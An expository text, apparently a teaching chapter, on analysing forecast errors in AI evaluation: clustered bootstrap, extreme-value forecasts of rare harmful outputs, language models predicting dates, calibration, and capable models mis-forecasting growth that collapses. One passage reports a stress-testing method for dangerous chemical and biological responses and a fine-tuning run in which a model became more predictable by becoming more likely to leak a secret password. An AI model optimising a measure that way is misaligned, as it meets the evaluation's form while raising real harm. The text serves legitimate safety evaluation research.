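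Grouping the errors by run can change whether the shortfall in coverage of NeuNeu's intervals is statistically significant. The 18 test runs produced 1,188 curves. If the curves were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be 1.2 percentage points, and the shortfall of 2.4 points would be significant. If coverage instead varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10/√18, or 2.4 points, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

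A bootstrap should therefore resample whole runs, keeping each run's tasks and checkpoints together. Schwethelm and colleagues did something similar by resampling groups of runs with the same budget and design. The error bars in the NeuNeu study show only how much the results change when the same network is retrained from five random starts. Supporting claims about new model families would require resampling whole families, but the test included only two, Pythia and a transformer-recurrent hybrid. Claims about new tasks have a similar problem if most of the tasks come from one exam.

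In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted test questions by year and found that the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models fell over time on a citation task but rose on questions about the news. A forecast based on the average of all earlier years would tend to be too high on the first task and too low on the second, year after year. In a larger test with 19 open models and 12 datasets, using only the latest year's accuracy cut the mean absolute error by about a third. Older results gave worse forecasts, and the largest errors grew fastest with age.

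### The worst case after deployment

A developer may test an AI system on a thousand prompts before millions of people use it, so the most dangerous prompts may never appear in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be. The method has five steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour.
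2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Sort the scores. The standard convention assumes that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of this fraction to the score, using only the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment.

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2 for the top 1% of prompts and −1.5 for the top 0.1%, which correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is −0.5, a probability of 19%. Even if a test on 1,000 prompts produces no harmful response, its results may still imply that the worst prompt in deployment will often produce one.

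Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. With 100 to 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 to 90,000 in deployment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They interpret both rates of underestimation as bias, because an unbiased method should be too low half the time. This test suits forecasts of the median, but not forecasts of the mean if the errors are skewed.

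Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break the error of this method into parts. They subtract the outcome from the forecast. With the order reversed, so that a positive error means that the worst case was worse than forecast, the parts are:

| Source of error | Sign of the error |
|---|---|
| Chance in which test prompts score highest | Varies, usually negative on average |
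| Scores rise more slowly than the line (lighter tail) | Negative |
| Scores rise faster than the line (heavier tail) | Positive |
| The test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt | Positive |

The first part has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. It tends to make forecasts too high because the highest test scores are, on a logarithmic scale, rarer than the standard convention assumes. A different convention can remove this average bias but not the scatter. The other parts depend on the model and the prompts. A heavier tail may already show as a bend in the test scores. If the test set lacks a kind of prompt, its scores can follow a perfect line and show no sign of the problem, so the remedy is a larger or more varied test set.

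Positive errors are the dangerous ones for developers, and they were common on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. These are far from eleven independent tests, because the models come from only two families and answered the same kind of prompt. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the models were independent, in which case it would occur about once in 2,000 times if errors of either sign were equally likely.

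The difference from the earlier study may arise because real users write more varied prompts. Jones and colleagues had a language model generate all the prompts for a given substance from one instruction, so their test set probably contained most kinds of prompt that appeared later.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is unusual because it changes the AI model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without the main safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability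 of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

### Language models that predict dates

Language models can also make forecasts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict scientific results published after their training data ended. In one type of question, the models were given a description of a result and predicted the month it would become public. The table gives the errors in months, as actual date minus predicted date, so a negative error means the result came sooner than the model predicted.

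| Model | Training data end | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −6.5 | −9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | −13 | −12.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | −10 | −15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | −12 | −25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | −26 | −35.9 |

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically conservative about timing. But the dataset includes only results that had appeared by March 2026, and this selection alone can make good forecasts look late.

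Suppose 100 results are each equally likely to appear at any time in the next 48 months, and a forecaster predicts month 24 for all of them. These forecasts are unbiased, but if a researcher collects the results after 12 months, about 25 will have appeared, in month 6 on average, and their mean error will be −18 months. The other 75 will appear in month 30 on average, with a mean error of +6 months, so including them would bring the overall mean to zero. Leaving out unresolved questions is another way of selecting cases by outcome.

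The effect is strongest for models with recent training data. For GPT-5.4, the results had to appear within about seven months of the end of its training data. A forecast within that period could be at most a few months too early, but a forecast could be years too late. The short period also explains why a simple baseline, always predicting the average date of the results, scored 0.857 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. If results were spread evenly over seven months, always choosing the middle month would score about 0.85, but only someone who already knew the period could choose it.

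Selection can't explain why GPT-4o's dates were much later than Llama 3.3's, because the two models had almost the same period to predict. Their median errors were −26 and −4 months. The fall from 26 months for GPT-4o to 6.5 for GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 had a much shorter period to predict.

A fair test would fix the questions in advance and score all of them. For each question, the model would give the probability that the result appears by certain dates, and a question still open on one of those dates would count as a "no" for that date. Wu and colleagues have begun to collect questions about future events. For one question, models predicted when AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use, given a record of 79.6% in April 2026. An agent reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. One early result is weak evidence, though, because the first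 questions to resolve are those where events moved fast.

### Residuals for yes-or-no questions

If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the error is still the outcome minus the forecast. A forecast of 70% has an error of +0.3 if the event happens and −0.7 if it doesn't. A single error is weak evidence about a forecaster's quality, since even a perfect forecaster is never exactly right unless the forecast is 0% or 100%. Across all questions with a forecast of 70%, the errors should average zero. Their variance should be p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so unequal variance across forecasts is expected. A test of normality serves no purpose because the error can take only two values for a given forecast.

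A tendency to answer yes or no shows up in the mean error. If 43% of the true answers are yes and a model's probabilities average 60%, its mean error is −0.17. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards yes, DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three leaned towards no. After correction for these tendencies, accuracy was 45% to 53%, about the same as guessing. Some of the "no" answers in the answer key may be wrong, because the researchers created many of these questions by altering real findings, and another laboratory could have found the altered result.

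The study also reports expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by the model's stated confidence and computes

Σ (n_k/n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where n_k is the number of answers in group k and n the total. It is a weighted average of the groups' mean errors without their signs. For yes-or-no questions it was between 0.16 and 0.31, so stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points. The direction was overconfidence for all six models. On multiple-choice questions about how a result would come about, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had errors of only 0.033 and 0.022, but the other four were at 0.2 or above. Good calibration on one type of question therefore doesn't guarantee it on another.

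None of the six models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The selection problem applies to any model tested this way, but the error sizes and the biases towards yes or no may differ in newer models.

### Growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. They ranked about 30 models on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores. They had each model forecast five quantiles of the later values and scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

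| Series | Forecast horizon | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a crash | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| Measles in the United States, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in the United States, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

Crashes alone don't explain the result, since better models did better when growth was linear. The problem was in the upper quantiles. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised their 90% quantile to match, while their 10% quantile barely changed. When growth stopped, the outcome was far below the upper quantile. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high.

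A yes-or-no question can fail to reveal such errors. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a day and later falls to 200. Two models forecast the later count, one with a 90% quantile of 5,000 and the other with 50,000. Both give a 40% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so both have an error of −0.4 on that yes-or-no question. The pinball loss of the 90% quantile is 480 for the first model and 4,980 for the second. In forecasts of a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (correlation +0.45) but worse on the full range of outcomes at the longest horizon (−0.42).

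The measles data are the best evidence because they include every season with adequate records. For COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, the researchers chose episodes in which the trend had changed. This favours cautious forecasters, just as judging only extreme outcomes favours forecasters who exaggerate. The simulated epidemics also all ended in a decline. A model that gave continued growth a reasonable probability would look bad on these four datasets even if its probabilities were right.

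The measles result still depends on the prompt. The original prompt gave only numbers, with no indication that they described a disease. Adding one sentence saying that they did changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison. Giving the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation.

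The correlations also come from models that differ in many ways at once, and several share a developer. A comparison within one family, Llama 3.1, is more controlled. On simulated epidemics, the 405-billion-parameter version did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, also made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of the series for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one.

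The models in the main comparison scored between 114 and 155 on the capability scale, and the strongest current models score above that range. Most of the experiments also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. In the strategy game, the correlation was more negative, at −0.56, among models that reasoned for longer at their default setting.
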